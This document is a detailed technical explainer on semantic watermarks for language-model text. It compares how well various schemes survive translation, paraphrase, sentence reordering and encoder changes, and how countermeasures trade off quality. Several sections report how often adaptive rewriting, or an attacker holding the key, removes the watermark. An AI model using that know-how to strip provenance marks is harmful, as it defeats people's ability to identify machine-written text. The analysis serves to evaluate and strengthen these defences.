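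X-SIR, a watermark by He and colleagues, uses a multilingual encoder to embed the preceding text, and similar embeddings lead the generator to favour similar sets of words. It also uses a dictionary to group words that mean the same in different languages, and the generator favours or disfavours each group as a whole. X-SIR held up better than the other schemes but remained vulnerable to one-way translation, particularly with Chinese and Arabic. The watermark was easier to detect when the text was translated back into its original language. It also survived translation into English better than out of it, probably because the dictionary groups English words more consistently.

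Al Ghanim and colleagues therefore suggest translating foreign text into English before running the detector. If a model originally wrote the text in English, this would translate it back. The provider would have to set its threshold using unwatermarked texts translated the same way, since translated prose may score differently from ordinary prose.

X-SIR trades text quality for robustness. An AI judge rated its English output at least as good as unmarked text in 34% of comparisons, against 47% for the green list. In Arabic, the figures were 26% and 56%.

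### A watermark designed for translation

Dual-Embedding Watermarking, the scheme in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, gives meaning a role in both the key and the mark, but without a hash. At each step, a multilingual encoder embeds the last three tokens. Each of the 32 most likely next tokens also has a vector, taken from the language model's own input table. Two secret random matrices project the context vector and the token vectors into one space of n = 3,072 dimensions. The generator then adds

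λ · tanh(γ√n · cos φ)

to the token's logit, where φ is the angle between the two projections, λ sets the strength of the watermark and γ is 0.5. The cosine of two unrelated vectors in so many dimensions is typically about 1/√n, so the factor √n brings it to a useful size. The tanh function keeps the result between −λ and λ.

The detector computes the same quantity for every token in the text and sums the results. A small change in either embedding changes the score only slightly, whereas a flipped SimHash bit replaces the whole key. Words with similar vectors receive similar scores, so replacing a word with a synonym or translation can preserve part of the evidence.

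The paper tests the scheme on 200-token texts that Llama-3.2-3B generated and GPT-4o-mini then paraphrased or translated. The table gives the TPR at a nominal FPR of 1%. SIR is X-SIR's predecessor and does not group words across languages.

| Scheme | Unedited | Paraphrased | In German | In French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-Embedding, λ = 2.5 | 99.9% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% |
| X-SIR | 91.9% | 58.6% | 29.3% | 21.3% |
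| SIR | 97.4% | 63.1% | 21.1% | 18.0% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.9% | 42.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Green list, three-token hash | 99.9% | 19.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| k-SemStamp | 81.9% | 24.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

At a nominal 5% false-positive rate, Dual-Embedding Watermarking detected 90.4% of the German texts and 75.4% of the French ones. The rate is nominal because the thresholds come from unmarked English text. According to the paper, translation may also shift the scores of unmarked text, so the true rates in German and French could be different.

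Another result in the same paper suggests that this shift is large. When marked text is compared with unmarked text in the same condition, the AUC for German is only 0.756 at λ = 2.5. If a share f of unmarked German texts exceeds the English threshold, an unmarked text stays below it with probability 1 − f. A marked text exceeds it with probability 0.904, so the AUC must be at least 0.904 × (1 − f). An AUC of 0.756 therefore requires f to be at least 16%, more than three times the 5% that the threshold was meant to allow.

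The true figure is probably much worse. If the marked and unmarked scores follow bell curves of equal width, about 63% of unmarked German texts would exceed the threshold. On the same assumption, a detector with a true 1% FPR would catch only about 9% of the marked German texts and 10% of the French ones. The watermark partly survives translation, since the AUC is well above 0.5, but the table greatly overstates its usefulness. The other schemes' scores may also have shifted, up or down. k-SemStamp flagged less than 1% of marked German texts, at a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked English texts, which suggests that German text in general scores low under that scheme.

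A shift in scores may also explain an odd result with other language models. On Gemma-7B, replacing its token vectors with those of Llama-3.2-3B raised detection in German from 3.9% to 50.6% at the nominal 1% FPR, while detection in French rose only from 17.9% to 18.7%. The paper treats the replacement as a promising way to improve robustness to translation, but German text may score high with Llama's vectors under this key whether or not it carries a watermark. Scoring unmarked German translations would show whether it does.

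The paper also tests what each embedding contributes by removing one of them. One variant keeps the meaningful context embedding but shuffles the token vectors among the tokens, so words with similar meanings get unrelated scores. At λ = 2.0 and a nominal 1% FPR, this variant detected 4.3% of German texts, compared with 43.8% for the full scheme. After English paraphrase, it detected 57.0%, compared with 35.2% for the full scheme. The German comparison has the same problem with thresholds, but it is consistent with Unigram's failure. A watermark that computes its key from meaning but marks individual words can survive paraphrase fairly well, but is almost undetectable after one-way translation.

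Several schemes of this general kind reach similar results on paraphrase alone. Dual-Embedding Watermarking had an AUC of 0.954 after paraphrase at λ = 2.5. *SemanticShift* (Li and Tan, 2026) reports up to 0.96 under strong paraphrasing for a scheme that also scores tokens by meaning.

Replacing the paper's default encoder, a multilingual version of MPNet, with multilingual E5 modestly raised the AUC at roughly equal text quality, from 0.756 to 0.794 in German and from 0.765 to 0.796 in French.

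A SimHash key would require more of the encoder than these continuous scores do. A search engine could easily match sentences to their translations at a cosine similarity of 0.8, provided that unrelated sentences scored lower. But that similarity corresponds to an angle of 37°, at which a four-bit key stays the same only 40% of the time. SimKey's encoder is also trained mainly on English, and Hou and colleagues fine-tuned SemStamp's on English news, so neither scheme as published has a sound basis for recognising translated text.

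### Drift without any edit

The embedding of an unchanged text can also change if the provider changes the software that computes it. The figures below are calculations from SimHash's formula, not measurements.

Replacing the encoder is the worst case. Two encoders can give every pair of sentences the same similarity and still place the sentences in completely different directions, because applying the same rotation to every vector leaves the angles between them unchanged. SimHash depends on the directions themselves. If the old hyperplanes are kept, each bit matches its old value about half the time, so a four-bit key survives in 6% of cases, no more often than for unrelated texts. If the new encoder outputs a different number of dimensions, the old hyperplanes can't be used at all. In either case, the detector can no longer recognise texts marked before the change, even if they are unedited.

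Fine-tuning an existing encoder is less drastic, but it affects every text at once. If it moved embeddings by 5°, 11% of four-bit keys would change even without any paraphrasing. A provider that fine-tuned its encoder to resist paraphrase better would therefore weaken the watermark in all the text it had already marked.

Rounding usually matters much less. If the provider stores each of an embedding's 384 numbers in 8 bits, with steps of 0.002, the rounding errors add up to an angle of about 0.6°, which changes roughly 1.4% of four-bit keys. Storing them in 16-bit floating point changes only about 3 keys in 10,000. The effect of quantising the encoder's weights is harder to predict, because the errors pass through many layers before they reach the embedding. Different processors also add numbers in a different order, which produces tiny discrepancies. A movement of 0.001° would change about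 one four-bit key in 45,000.

To keep old texts detectable, a provider has to freeze the encoder's weights, its tokeniser, the rule that combines token vectors into one embedding, and the salt. SemStamp also needs the same sentence splitter, and k-SemStamp the same cluster centres. Diaa and colleagues sensibly treat the exact version of the encoder as part of the secret key. For detection, Dual-Embedding Watermarking needs the language model's tokeniser and the table of projected token vectors, but not the model itself, so the provider must keep the tokeniser and table after retiring the model.

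A provider that wants a better encoder can keep the old one for old texts and run both detectors, but each added version raises the chance of a false alarm. Five independent detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, would together flag 4.9% of unmarked texts, so the provider would have to raise all five thresholds. Before a smaller change, such as a software update, the provider can embed a fixed sample of texts with the old and new software and count how many signatures differ.

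### Reordering, splitting and merging sentences

The angle between a sentence and its paraphrase is meaningful only if the detector compares the right two sentences. Someone who rewrites a whole text can also reorder the sentences and move the boundaries between them. Diaa and colleagues call all these changes embedding displacement, because in each case the detector tests a different embedding from the one the generator chose.

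Reordering sentences weakens SemStamp's watermark even when the wording is unchanged, because each sentence determines the valid regions for the next. Moving one sentence gives three sentences a new predecessor: the moved sentence, the one that used to follow it and the one that follows it now. In a text of twelve valid sentences, this lowers the expected z from 6.0 to 4.5. If every sentence gets a new predecessor, the expected z drops to nearly zero. PMark's secret bits depend on a sentence's position, so a moved sentence matches its new bits only by chance.

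Merging two sentences affects up to two of SemStamp's tests, while splitting one affects up to three. The merged sentence has a new embedding, which also determines the valid regions for the next sentence, and the detector has one fewer sentence to count. When Diaa and colleagues separately tested rewording, reordering and changing sentence boundaries, each lowered k-SemStamp's score.

They then measured how often rewriting could remove a watermark without losing the content. An AI judge scored how completely and accurately each rewrite kept the original's content and whether it added or contradicted anything. A rewrite counted as successful only if the detector missed it at a 5% false positive rate and the judge gave it at least 18 of 20 points (90%). The rewriter had no access to the key, the detector or the provider's encoder. The table gives the success rates for three kinds of rewriting,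 where a lower rate means the watermark is harder to remove. Dipper is a public model that paraphrases whole texts, and the adaptive method takes the published design of each watermark into account. The quality score is an AI judge's rating of the marked text before any rewriting. Unmarked text scored 84.9.

| Scheme | Sentence by sentence | Dipper | Adaptive | Quality score | Candidates per sentence |
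|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemStamp | 11.9% | 39.7% | 47.9% | 80.4 | 8.8 |
| k-SemStamp | 5.2% | 30.3% | 33.3% | 80.6 | 4.9 |
| PMark | 2.8% | 26.9% | 46.1% | 86.0 | 64.0 |
| SAMark | 15.6% | 18.7% | 32.6% | 81.5 | 64.0 |
| SwordStamp | 5.2% | 6.5% | 18.7% | 78.6 | 103.2 |
| k-SwordStamp | 3.3% | 4.5% | 10.8% | 76.2 | 107.4 |

Adaptive rewriting succeeded against the four existing schemes on 32.6% to 47.9% of documents. Tests with sentence-by-sentence paraphrase are too easy, and PMark is the clearest example. It withstood these tests better than any other existing scheme, but lost its watermark more than sixteen times as often under adaptive rewriting.

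Some of these successes did not depend on the attack, since the detectors also miss some unedited marked text. SAMark's detector missed 14% of marked documents before any rewriting, compared with 3% for k-SemStamp's. A stricter threshold makes removal easier, and at a 1% false positive rate the adaptive success rates for the four schemes rise to between 48% and 61%.

### Three countermeasures and their cost

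Diaa and colleagues modified SemStamp and k-SemStamp in three ways to produce SwordStamp and k-SwordStamp. One change has the generator sample 64 candidates and keep the one deepest inside a valid region, instead of accepting the first valid one, so that a paraphrase has to move the embedding further to leave the region.

Second, the valid regions stay the same throughout, so the detector can count the sentences that fall in them in any order. This is the sentence-level equivalent of Unigram's single green list, and the key no longer depends on the text. SwordStamp still uses SimHash to check where each new sentence falls, but it no longer computes a key from the meaning of the previous one.

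With fixed regions, an unwatermarked text on one subject can score high if most of its sentences fall in a few regions that happen to be valid. Diaa and colleagues therefore had to raise k-SemStamp's threshold at a 5% FPR from 1.76 to 2.84. The generated text also became more repetitive, so they added a rule that prefers a valid region different from that of the previous sentence.

The third change replaces sentences with shorter units called semspans. The software cuts a long sentence at the point where the embeddings of the five words before and the five words after differ most, and repeats this until no unit has more than 15 words. If someone later joins two sentences, the software may well cut them at the original boundary, since it uses changes of meaning instead of punctuation. Shorter units also give the detector more items to count.

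For k-SemStamp, choosing the deepest candidate lowered the adaptive success rate from 33.3% to 20.0%, and fixing the valid regions lowered it to 12.1%. The rule against repetition raised it to 22.6%, and semspans lowered it to 10.8%. The first two changes account for nearly all of the improvement. After them, the quality score was 76.0 and the generator needed 64 candidates per sentence, compared with 76.2 and 107 in the final version. The final version produces less repetitive text, though, and detects 97.0% of unedited texts at a 5% FPR, up from 94.5%.

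For SemStamp, whose regions come from SimHash, the same changes lowered the adaptive success rate from 47.9% to 18.7%. The clusters of k-SwordStamp therefore remain the more robust choice, but the quality score fell by 4.4 points from k-SemStamp to k-SwordStamp, compared with 1.8 points from SemStamp to SwordStamp. The largest loss for k-SwordStamp was in informativeness, which fell from 74.5 to 68.0. The added computation is a bigger drawback than these losses, since k-SwordStamp samples about 22 times as many candidates per sentence as k-SemStamp.

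Diaa and colleagues also tested a much stronger opponent, who has the provider's detector and secret key. This opponent removed the watermark and kept the content intact in 39.7% of k-SwordStamp documents and 65.5% of k-SemStamp documents. Evading k-SwordStamp often damaged the text, as its designers intended. With enough attempts, 85.4% of the k-SwordStamp rewrites escaped detection, but fewer than half of those kept enough of the content to count as successful removals.

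All these results come from English news texts of up to 256 tokens, written by one eight-billion-parameter model. AI judges scored both quality and content. The adaptive rewriting used a model with only three billion parameters. A current model would probably preserve the content better and succeed more often, so the 10.8% is best read as a lower bound on how often k-SwordStamp would fail.

### Replacing regions with a continuous score

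SwordStamp still has boundaries that a sentence can cross. SemField, the watermark by Gumma and colleagues, has none. The secret key determines a single random direction ω, whose coordinates are independent Gaussian numbers. For a text whose sentences have the unit-length embeddings x₁ to x_T, the score is

Z = ⟨ω, A⟩ / ‖A‖, where A = x₁ + … + x_T

For each new sentence, the generator samples 64 candidates and keeps the one that raises Z the most. Across keys, the score of an unmarked text follows a standard normal distribution, so a high score is evidence of the watermark. Reordering intact sentences doesn't change the sum A, and therefore doesn't change the score. Adding or deleting a sentence changes A by only one term.

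Embedding drift damages this score much less than it damages a hashed key. Suppose a paraphrase turns the direction of A by an angle θ, independently of ω. The expected score then falls from Z to Z cos θ, with a random error of about sin θ. At 20°, a score of 4 becomes 3.76 ± 0.34, while a four-bit SimHash key changes 38% of the time.

In tests on three small language models, SemField and its variant, which can also favour the direction opposite to ω, averaged a TPR of 88–90% at 1% FPR. The best competing scheme on each model, from a group that included SwordStamp and k-SwordStamp, reached 77.6% to 81.7%. But SemField needs a frozen encoder as much as the hashed schemes do, because ω has no useful relation to the vectors of any other encoder.

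## Texts that lie near a hash boundary

Any scheme that turns an embedding into a discrete key must have boundaries, whereas SemField's score has none. A very small rewording can change the key of a text close to a boundary, and no choice of encoder or hyperplanes completely prevents this.

### The chain argument

If a provider wants two texts to have different keys, and a chain of small rewordings leads from one to the other, at least one rewording in the chain has to change the key. Otherwise each text would have the same key as the one before it, and the texts at the two ends would share a key.

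The argument works because having the same key is transitive, while having nearly the same meaning is not. "The council delayed the vote until Friday" can become "put off the vote until Friday", then "until the end of the week", then "until the weekend", then "until Saturday". Each version is close to the one before, but the last names a different day. Changing "the end of the week" to "the weekend" arguably goes beyond rewording, but the hash depends only on angles, and this change may turn the embedding less than the harmless one from "delayed" to "put off".

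The weaker premise is that such chains exist. Boundaries have to run somewhere on the sphere because it is connected, but only scattered points on it are embeddings of texts anyone would write. If plausible texts formed clusters with wide gaps between them, a designer could run every boundary through the gaps, and no small rewording would cross one. The clusters of k-SemStamp are an attempt at this.

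This reply has some force for short texts on a narrow subject, but much less for longer ones. A writer could turn a twenty-sentence passage about the council into one about octopuses by replacing one sentence at a time. The passages in between would be odd mixtures, but people do write texts that mix unrelated subjects. If the passage's embedding is the average of its sentences' embeddings, and the two topics are 90° apart, no replacement turns the embedding by more than 6°. The designer also has to find the gaps before the text exists, and a region that is empty in one provider's sample of news may contain many poems.

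So some small steps must change the key, but the argument doesn't determine how many. The number depends on how close texts lie to the boundaries and how far a rewording moves them.

### The chance that one bit flips

Take an embedding v of length 1 and a hyperplane whose normal vector n also has length 1. Suppose v lies on the positive side with margin m, so that ⟨n, v⟩ = m. A paraphrase turns v by an angle θ, which gives

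v′ = v cos θ + w sin θ

where w is a unit vector perpendicular to v. The inner product that decides the bit becomes

⟨n, v′⟩ = m cos θ + ⟨n, w⟩ sin θ

The bit flips if this is negative, which happens when ⟨n, w⟩ < −m / tan θ. If the direction of the drift has nothing to do with the hyperplane, ⟨n, w⟩ is approximately Gaussian in h dimensions, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√h. Therefore

Pr[bit flips] ≈ Φ(−m√h / tan θ)

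where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below x. The table gives values calculated for h = 768, the size of SemStamp's embeddings.

| Margin m | Drift of 5° | 10° | 20° | 35° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 6% | 22% | 35% |
| 0.02 | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 6% | 21% |
| 0.04 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 6% |

If a text lies exactly on the hyperplane, its bit flips half the time, however small the drift. SimHash's formula gives a flip probability of 11% at 20°, which is the average of the 20° column over all margins when embeddings are spread evenly over the sphere. This average combines texts whose bit almost never flips with texts whose bit flips nearly half the time.

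Most texts lie close to a boundary. In 768 dimensions, half of all evenly spread embeddings are within 1.4° of any given hyperplane. Moving an embedding by 20° still leaves most of its hash bits unchanged, because nearly all of the movement is parallel to any given hyperplane. The component perpendicular to the hyperplane is typically about sin 20° / √768, or 0.012.

In the worst case, the embedding drifts straight towards the hyperplane, and with a margin of 0.02 the bit flips after only arcsin(0.02) ≈ 1.15°. Guaranteeing the bit against every possible drift of 20° would require a margin of sin 20° ≈ 0.34, which is more than nine standard deviations from the average and which practically no text reaches. The 6% in the table therefore applies to a paraphraser whose changes are unrelated to the hyperplanes. It does not apply to someone who can find out where the hyperplanes are. It might not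 apply to an innocent paraphraser either, because one that always simplifies or always adds formality could push many embeddings in the same direction.

### Rejecting sentences near a hyperplane

SemStamp can avoid dangerous positions because it chooses whole sentences. Hou and colleagues accept a candidate with embedding v only if it falls in a valid region and also satisfies

min_i |cos(n_i, v)| > m

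for all the hyperplanes' normal vectors n_i. They use three hyperplanes and m = 0.02. In their tests, a larger margin made signatures more consistent after paraphrase but slowed generation.

The flip formula suggests that, if embeddings are spread evenly, the rule lowers the average flip probability per bit at 20° from 11% to about 1% and raises the survival rate of three-bit signatures from 70% to 97%. At 35°, survival rises from 52% to 78%. An even mixture of 5° and 35° drifts matches SemStamp's measured consistency of 0.72, and for that mixture the rule would raise consistency to about 0.89. These gains are calculations that assume drifts are unrelated to the hyperplanes.

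The rule is needed because many sentences lie near a hyperplane, and it rejects many candidates for the same reason. If embeddings are evenly spread, 42% of sentences lie within 0.02 of a given hyperplane, and only 19% are farther than that from all three. Since a quarter of the regions are valid, the generator would accept about one candidate in 21. Hou and colleagues report 5.26 candidates per accepted sentence without the rule, and either 13.8 or 20.9 with it. Sun and colleagues sampled 300 continuations for each of 100 prompts and found that only 4% of the sentences a model would naturally write met SemStamp's conditions.

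These counts also show that SemStamp's boundaries run through regions where plausible text lies, contrary to the suggestion that boundaries might avoid it. The rise from 5.26 candidates to 13.8 or 20.9 implies that roughly 60–75% of otherwise valid sentences, all of which a language model had just written, were too close to a hyperplane.

SwordStamp goes further by choosing the deepest of 64 candidates. Neither method can protect the prompt, though, because the provider can't reject what the user wrote. This matters because SemStamp uses the prompt's signature to choose the valid regions for the first sentence.

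### Contexts that the generator cannot reject

A token-level key module such as SimKey faces the prompt's problem at every position, because the context already exists when it computes a key. To reject that context, the generator would have to delete words it has written and try again. It could instead bias sampling toward tokens that move the next context away from a hyperplane, but each token would then have to both carry the watermark and position the next context, and the watermark would no longer leave the model's distribution unchanged on average.

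The generator could also leave a token unmarked when its context is near a boundary, and the detector could skip those positions, but this would weaken detection. SimKey uses 384 dimensions and four bits, so about 77% of evenly spread contexts lie within 0.02 of at least one hyperplane. Among the remaining 23%, 90% of keys survive a drift of 20°, compared with 62% overall. Evidence is proportional to the survival rate times the square root of the number of positions, so skipping reduces it from 0.62 to 0.90 × √0.23 ≈ 0.43, and the detector would need about twice as much text.

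A detector would do better to keep every position and give more weight to those with large margins, whose keys have probably survived. By the same calculation, ideal weights would save only about a tenth of the text. SimKey loses keys at a drift of 20° mainly because too many contexts lie near boundaries, and a detector can't change that afterwards.

### Trying neighbouring signatures

The detector can still use the margins to guess which bits have flipped. As in multiprobe search, it could flip the bit with the smallest margin, compute a second key from the resulting signature, and keep the better of the two scores.

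For four bits and a drift of 20°, numerical integration of the flip formula gives an 84% chance that one of these two signatures is the original, compared with 62% for the unchanged signature alone. The chance rises to 94% if the detector tries the unchanged signature and all four that differ from it in one bit.

Each extra key also weakens the evidence, as with SimKey's four indices. With exponential-minimum sampling, a token that had probability 0.3 contributes a signal of 0.70 standard deviations under a single key, 0.54 when the detector takes the better of two keys, and 0.32 when it takes the best of five. Multiplying by the chance of having the right key gives 0.44 for one signature, 0.45 for two and 0.30 for five, so a second signature adds almost nothing and using five is worse than using one. For SimKey, going from four keys per token to eight would lower this product from 0.23 to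 0.19. A second signature helps more with rarer tokens. At a probability of 0.1 and with a single SimHash instance, it would reduce the text needed by about a third.

Probing raises the detection threshold much less when one key covers a whole document, because the detector then makes one choice instead of hundreds. If it tried all 16 four-bit signatures, it would always try the right key. Keeping a 1% false-positive rate would raise the threshold from 2.3 to 3.2 standard deviations, so the detector would need a little less than twice as much text. But the embedding would then contribute nothing, since the provider could just as well pick one of 16 keys at random.

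### Correcting errors with stored data

A fuzzy extractor is a standard cryptographic way to get a stable key from a noisy reading such as a fingerprint. It produces a key and public helper data from the first reading. Combining the helper data with a later reading that is close enough to the first yields exactly the same key. The part that corrects the errors is called a secure sketch.

One construction applies an error-correcting code directly to SimHash bits. Let s be a 15-bit signature, and let c be a random choice from the 32 codewords of a code that corrects up to three wrong bits. The system derives the key from c and stores the helper data p = s ⊕ c, where ⊕ gives a 1 wherever two strings differ and a 0 elsewhere. After a paraphrase, the signature is s′, and s′ ⊕ p equals c except where s′ differs from s. If they differ in at most three positions, the code recovers c. At a drift of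 20°, recovery succeeds 92% of the time. An ordinary five-bit signature, which also has 32 possible values, stays unchanged only 55% of the time at the same drift.

The gain comes from putting the original text in the middle of its own region, so it never starts near the edge. The chain argument still applies, since a long enough series of rewordings will lead out of the region.

A detector that has only the text has no helper data. The system could still round each signature to the nearest codeword, but this would only change the shape of the regions in the embedding space, and some texts would still lie near a boundary. There is also no good place to store the helper data. File metadata is lost when someone copies the text, and a second watermark that carried the data would have to survive paraphrase, which is the original problem.

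That leaves a log on the provider's side. With a log, the provider could draw a random key for each response, instead of deriving it from a hash, and store the key with the response's embedding. The detector would look up the thousand stored embeddings nearest to the suspect text and try their keys. Hash boundaries would hardly matter, because the right embedding only has to be among the thousand for the watermark test to identify it. Huang and Wan's search by meaning is similar. Trying a thousand keys raises the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate from 2.3 to about 4.3 standard deviations, so detection needs 3.4 times as much text.

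The provider would also have to keep a log of what its users generated, even if only as vectors, and no one without the log could run the detector. With the log, the provider could compare texts directly without a watermark, though a watermark would still help distinguish a paraphrase of the model's response from an independent text on the same subject.

### Counting near misses

A scheme that needs no key for each context can give partial credit for a near miss. Dabiriaghdam and Wang (2025), in *SimMark*, mark a text through the similarity between neighbouring sentences. The generator resamples each sentence, up to 100 times, until its cosine similarity s to the previous one falls between a = 0.68 and b = 0.76. The detector gives each pair of sentences a score of

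c(s) = 1 if a ≤ s ≤ b, and e^(−K·d) otherwise

where d is the distance from s to the nearer end of the interval and K = 250. If C is the sum of these scores over N pairs, and p₀ is the share of pairs in human text that fall in the interval, the test statistic is

z = (C − p₀N) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)N)

The soft edge is so narrow that a pair missing the interval by 0.004, or about a third of a degree, scores 0.37, and one missing it by 0.02 scores less than 0.01. Unsurprisingly, soft counting raised the TPR at 1% FPR by only 1.6 to 2.3 percentage points after Pegasus paraphrase. A pair that starts in the middle of the interval falls outside it if its two sentences each drift about 14° in unrelated directions.

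In its own tests, SimMark still detected 59.7% of news texts at a 1% false positive rate after GPT-3.5 had paraphrased them sentence by sentence, compared with 33.9% for SemStamp and 55.5% for k-SemStamp. The soft edge can't account for much of this advantage.

HammingMark, the scheme by Sun and colleagues that accepts a sentence if at least six of its eight bits match the previous sentence's, softens the test much more. Let M_t be the number of agreeing bits between sentences t − 1 and t. Sun and colleagues offer two detectors for a text of n sentences with b-bit signatures:

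Edge Vote = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ 1[M_t ≥ 6]

Global Bits = (1 / (b(n − 1))) · Σ M_t

Edge Vote counts only the pairs that still pass the generator's test, so a pair that falls from six agreeing bits to five contributes nothing. For the same pair, Global Bits loses only one bit from its total. A flipped bit in one sentence can change M_t by at most one, so the loss is proportional to the number of flips. On web text from Mistral-7B, after four kinds of paraphrase, Edge Vote detected 85–92% of texts at a 1% false positive rate, and Global Bits detected 91–94%.

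The generator needs only 2.2 candidates per sentence, because 58% of the sentences the model naturally writes already pass. This high pass rate is also a reason to doubt the detection rates. If each pair in an unmarked ten-sentence text passes independently with probability 0.58, all nine pairs pass in 0.7% of texts. Edge Vote would then have to require all nine pairs to pass to keep its false-positive rate below 1%, and a paraphrase would rarely leave all nine intact. The results are easier to explain if the tested passages were longer, or if the unmarked texts used to set the threshold were less coherent than the model's own writing.

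In both SimMark and HammingMark, an ordinary text can score high under every key. Two sentences 45° apart agree on six bits out of eight on average, whichever hyperplanes the provider draws. A repetitive contract or a list of similar items may therefore look watermarked. In SimMark, the similarity depends only on the encoder and its settings, not on a random key. Gumma and colleagues diluted 500 unmarked documents with unmarked sentences from other texts until the additions made up 80% of each document, and SimMark's mean score rose from 0.22 to 12.39.

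### Why a continuous score escapes the chain

SemField avoids this weakness because an unmarked text's score follows a standard normal distribution over the choice of the secret direction ω, however repetitive the text is.

When the embeddings of two texts are at an angle θ, the texts' scores have a correlation of cos θ, which is approximately 1 − θ²/2 for small angles. The drop in correlation is therefore proportional to the square of the angle, whereas the chance that a SimHash bit flips is proportional to the angle. At 5°, the expected score falls by 0.4%, but a four-bit key changes 11% of the time.

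Suppose a chain of texts connects two unrelated topics in nine steps of 10° each. Even the best four-bit key must change at least 10% of the time on at least one of those steps. With a continuous score, the first and last texts can be uncorrelated even though each text's score has a correlation of about 0.985 with the next. The loss per step is only 1.5% because, for small angles, it grows with the square of the angle. The chain argument doesn't apply to continuous scores, because each score can be close to the next without the first being close to the last.

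The worst case is no better than before, though. Gumma and colleagues prove that the scores of two unit vectors u and v differ by at most

‖ω‖ · √(2(1 − cos θ))

In 768 dimensions, ‖ω‖ is about 27.7, so turning the embedding by 20° can change the score by at most 9.6, about twice the score of a typical marked text. A document that scores 4.6 against a threshold of 2.8 is certain to remain detectable only if its embedding turns by less than about 3.7°. Like the margin rule, SemField relies on the embedding's drift being unrelated to the secret.

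### SemField under whole-document rewriting

In their hardest test, Gumma and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrite whole documents and avoid the original wording where possible. They used 500 prompts from news text and three small base models. To imitate real use, they fixed each detector's threshold in advance using 10,000 unmarked documents. The table gives the TPR at a nominal 1% FPR. SemField-PL is the polarity-locked variant, in which the first sentence determines whether the text leans towards ω or away from it.

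| Scheme | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 8.2% | 9.8% | 10.4% |
| SemStamp | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| SimMark | 12.4% | 15.2% | 18.6% |
| SwordStamp | 22.8% | 21.5% | 20.8% |
| AliMark | 33.4% | 32.2% | 42.2% |
| SAMark | 43.6% | 47.0% | 46.6% |
| SemField | 66.2% | 69.0% | 67.4% |
| SemField-PL | 68.6% | 78.0% | 71.8% |

When Gumma and colleagues instead set the threshold using each test's own unmarked texts, SemField-PL detected 66.4%, 76.0% and 69.2%. SemStamp detected 8.8% on Qwen3 and 13.2% on OPT.

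SemField's lead over SemStamp overstates the benefit of dropping boundaries. All the semantic schemes used the same standard encoder, so SemStamp may have run without the encoder its designers had trained on paraphrases. SemField also picks the best of 64 candidates, whereas SemStamp accepts the first valid one. In a smaller test with 100 documents, SemField-PL's average TPR over clean and paraphrased text was 90.2% with 64 candidates and 4.0% with two. SwordStamp and AliMark are fairer comparisons because they also choose among 64 candidates per step. SemField still detected about three times as many texts as SwordStamp and 1.6 to 2.1 times as many as AliMark. Those two schemes differ from SemField in other ways, so the continuous score probably explains much of this lead, but not all of it.

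Rewriting lowered SemField's mean score on OPT from 4.42 to 3.09. Rotating the document's embedding by about 46° in a random direction would have the same effect, and a four-bit key survives a rotation of that size only 31% of the time. The actual rotation may be smaller, because the generator picks sentences that lean towards ω, sometimes due to their wording, and a rewrite would remove that part of the lean first.

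The cutoffs show that a fixed ω has the same problem as fixed hyperplanes. In theory, 1% of unmarked texts score above 2.33 on the one-sided test. The measured cutoff was about 2.56, because the theory averages over keys and a provider uses only one. The theoretical cutoff would have given a false-positive rate of nearly 2%. Measuring the cutoff fixes this for texts like those in the sample. Across 100 different keys, each with its own measured cutoff, a document's own key detected it 99.5% of the time and a wrong key 1.07% of the time.

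### What a score cannot do

Exponential-minimum sampling and SynthID-Text need a fresh random-looking number for every token. A cryptographic hash provides one by giving unrelated outputs for inputs that differ in a single bit. SemField instead relies on similar inputs getting similar scores, so its score can't serve as a seed. Without a discrete key, it can't use any of the token-level mark modules, which mark a text as the model writes it, and has to generate 64 versions of every sentence.

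SemField-PL needs candidate sentences that differ in meaning. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 made the candidates more varied and lifted the true positive rate after rewriting from 66.4% to 91.8% on Llama, but perplexity rose from 6.9 to 34.7. Candidate answers to a factual question vary little in meaning, and Gumma and colleagues tested only base models continuing news stories.

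SemField uses the same direction ω for every text, so it pushes all of a provider's output slightly towards the same meanings. SemField-PL weakens this effect by allowing either sign. Averaging over keys would not restore the model's own distribution, because a candidate that differs from the rest is more likely to have the highest projection than one in the middle. Since the preference never changes, an observer with enough output could start to learn it, as with Unigram's single green list.

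SemField-PL scored 0.66 to 0.82 on MAUVE, higher than any rival. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing, on a scale from 0 to 1. SynthID-Text scored only about 0.02, although it is designed to leave the model's distribution unchanged on average, so the scores may reflect something other than the watermarks, such as differences in length or formatting.

Gumma and colleagues also consider scores that are more sensitive to differences in meaning. With a polynomial score of degree k, the scores of two texts separated by an angle θ have a correlation of (cos θ)^k. At degree 4, the correlation is 0.78 for texts 20° apart and 0.06 for texts 60° apart, a much wider gap than the plain score's 0.94 and 0.50. They warn that a higher degree also makes paraphrasing change the score more. At degree 50, texts 20° apart have a correlation of only 0.04, so a paraphrase would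 change the score almost as completely as a new key would.

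## When different meanings receive the same key

SemField avoids hash boundaries by giving up discrete keys, but token-level schemes need discrete keys. Their hash must give the same key to paraphrases and different keys to contexts with different meanings. Contexts with different meanings can still receive the same key if there are too few keys or if the encoder places those meanings close together.

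### Sixty-four keys

Four bits allow 2⁴ = 16 signatures, and SimKey hashes each signature together with one of four indices, so a provider's salt yields at most 64 keys for all the text the provider's model writes. Under a given index, two unrelated contexts whose embeddings are 90° apart share a signature one time in 16. At 60° apart, two contexts share one a fifth of the time.

If a generator picked among all 64 keys at random with equal probability, it would typically repeat one after about ten tokens. Text that stays on one subject uses fewer keys. If the signatures never changed, the generator would have only four keys and would repeat one after about three tokens.

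Eight bits would raise the number of keys to 1,024, but a key would then survive a drift of 20° only 39% of the time, down from 62%. Sixteen bits would give 262,144 keys and a survival rate of 15%. The exponent ρ determines this tradeoff between the number of keys and their survival rate, so no choice of bit count avoids it. More indices would add keys without affecting survival, but the detector has to try them all. With 64 indices instead of four, it would need about 110 times as much text for tokens that had probability 0.3.

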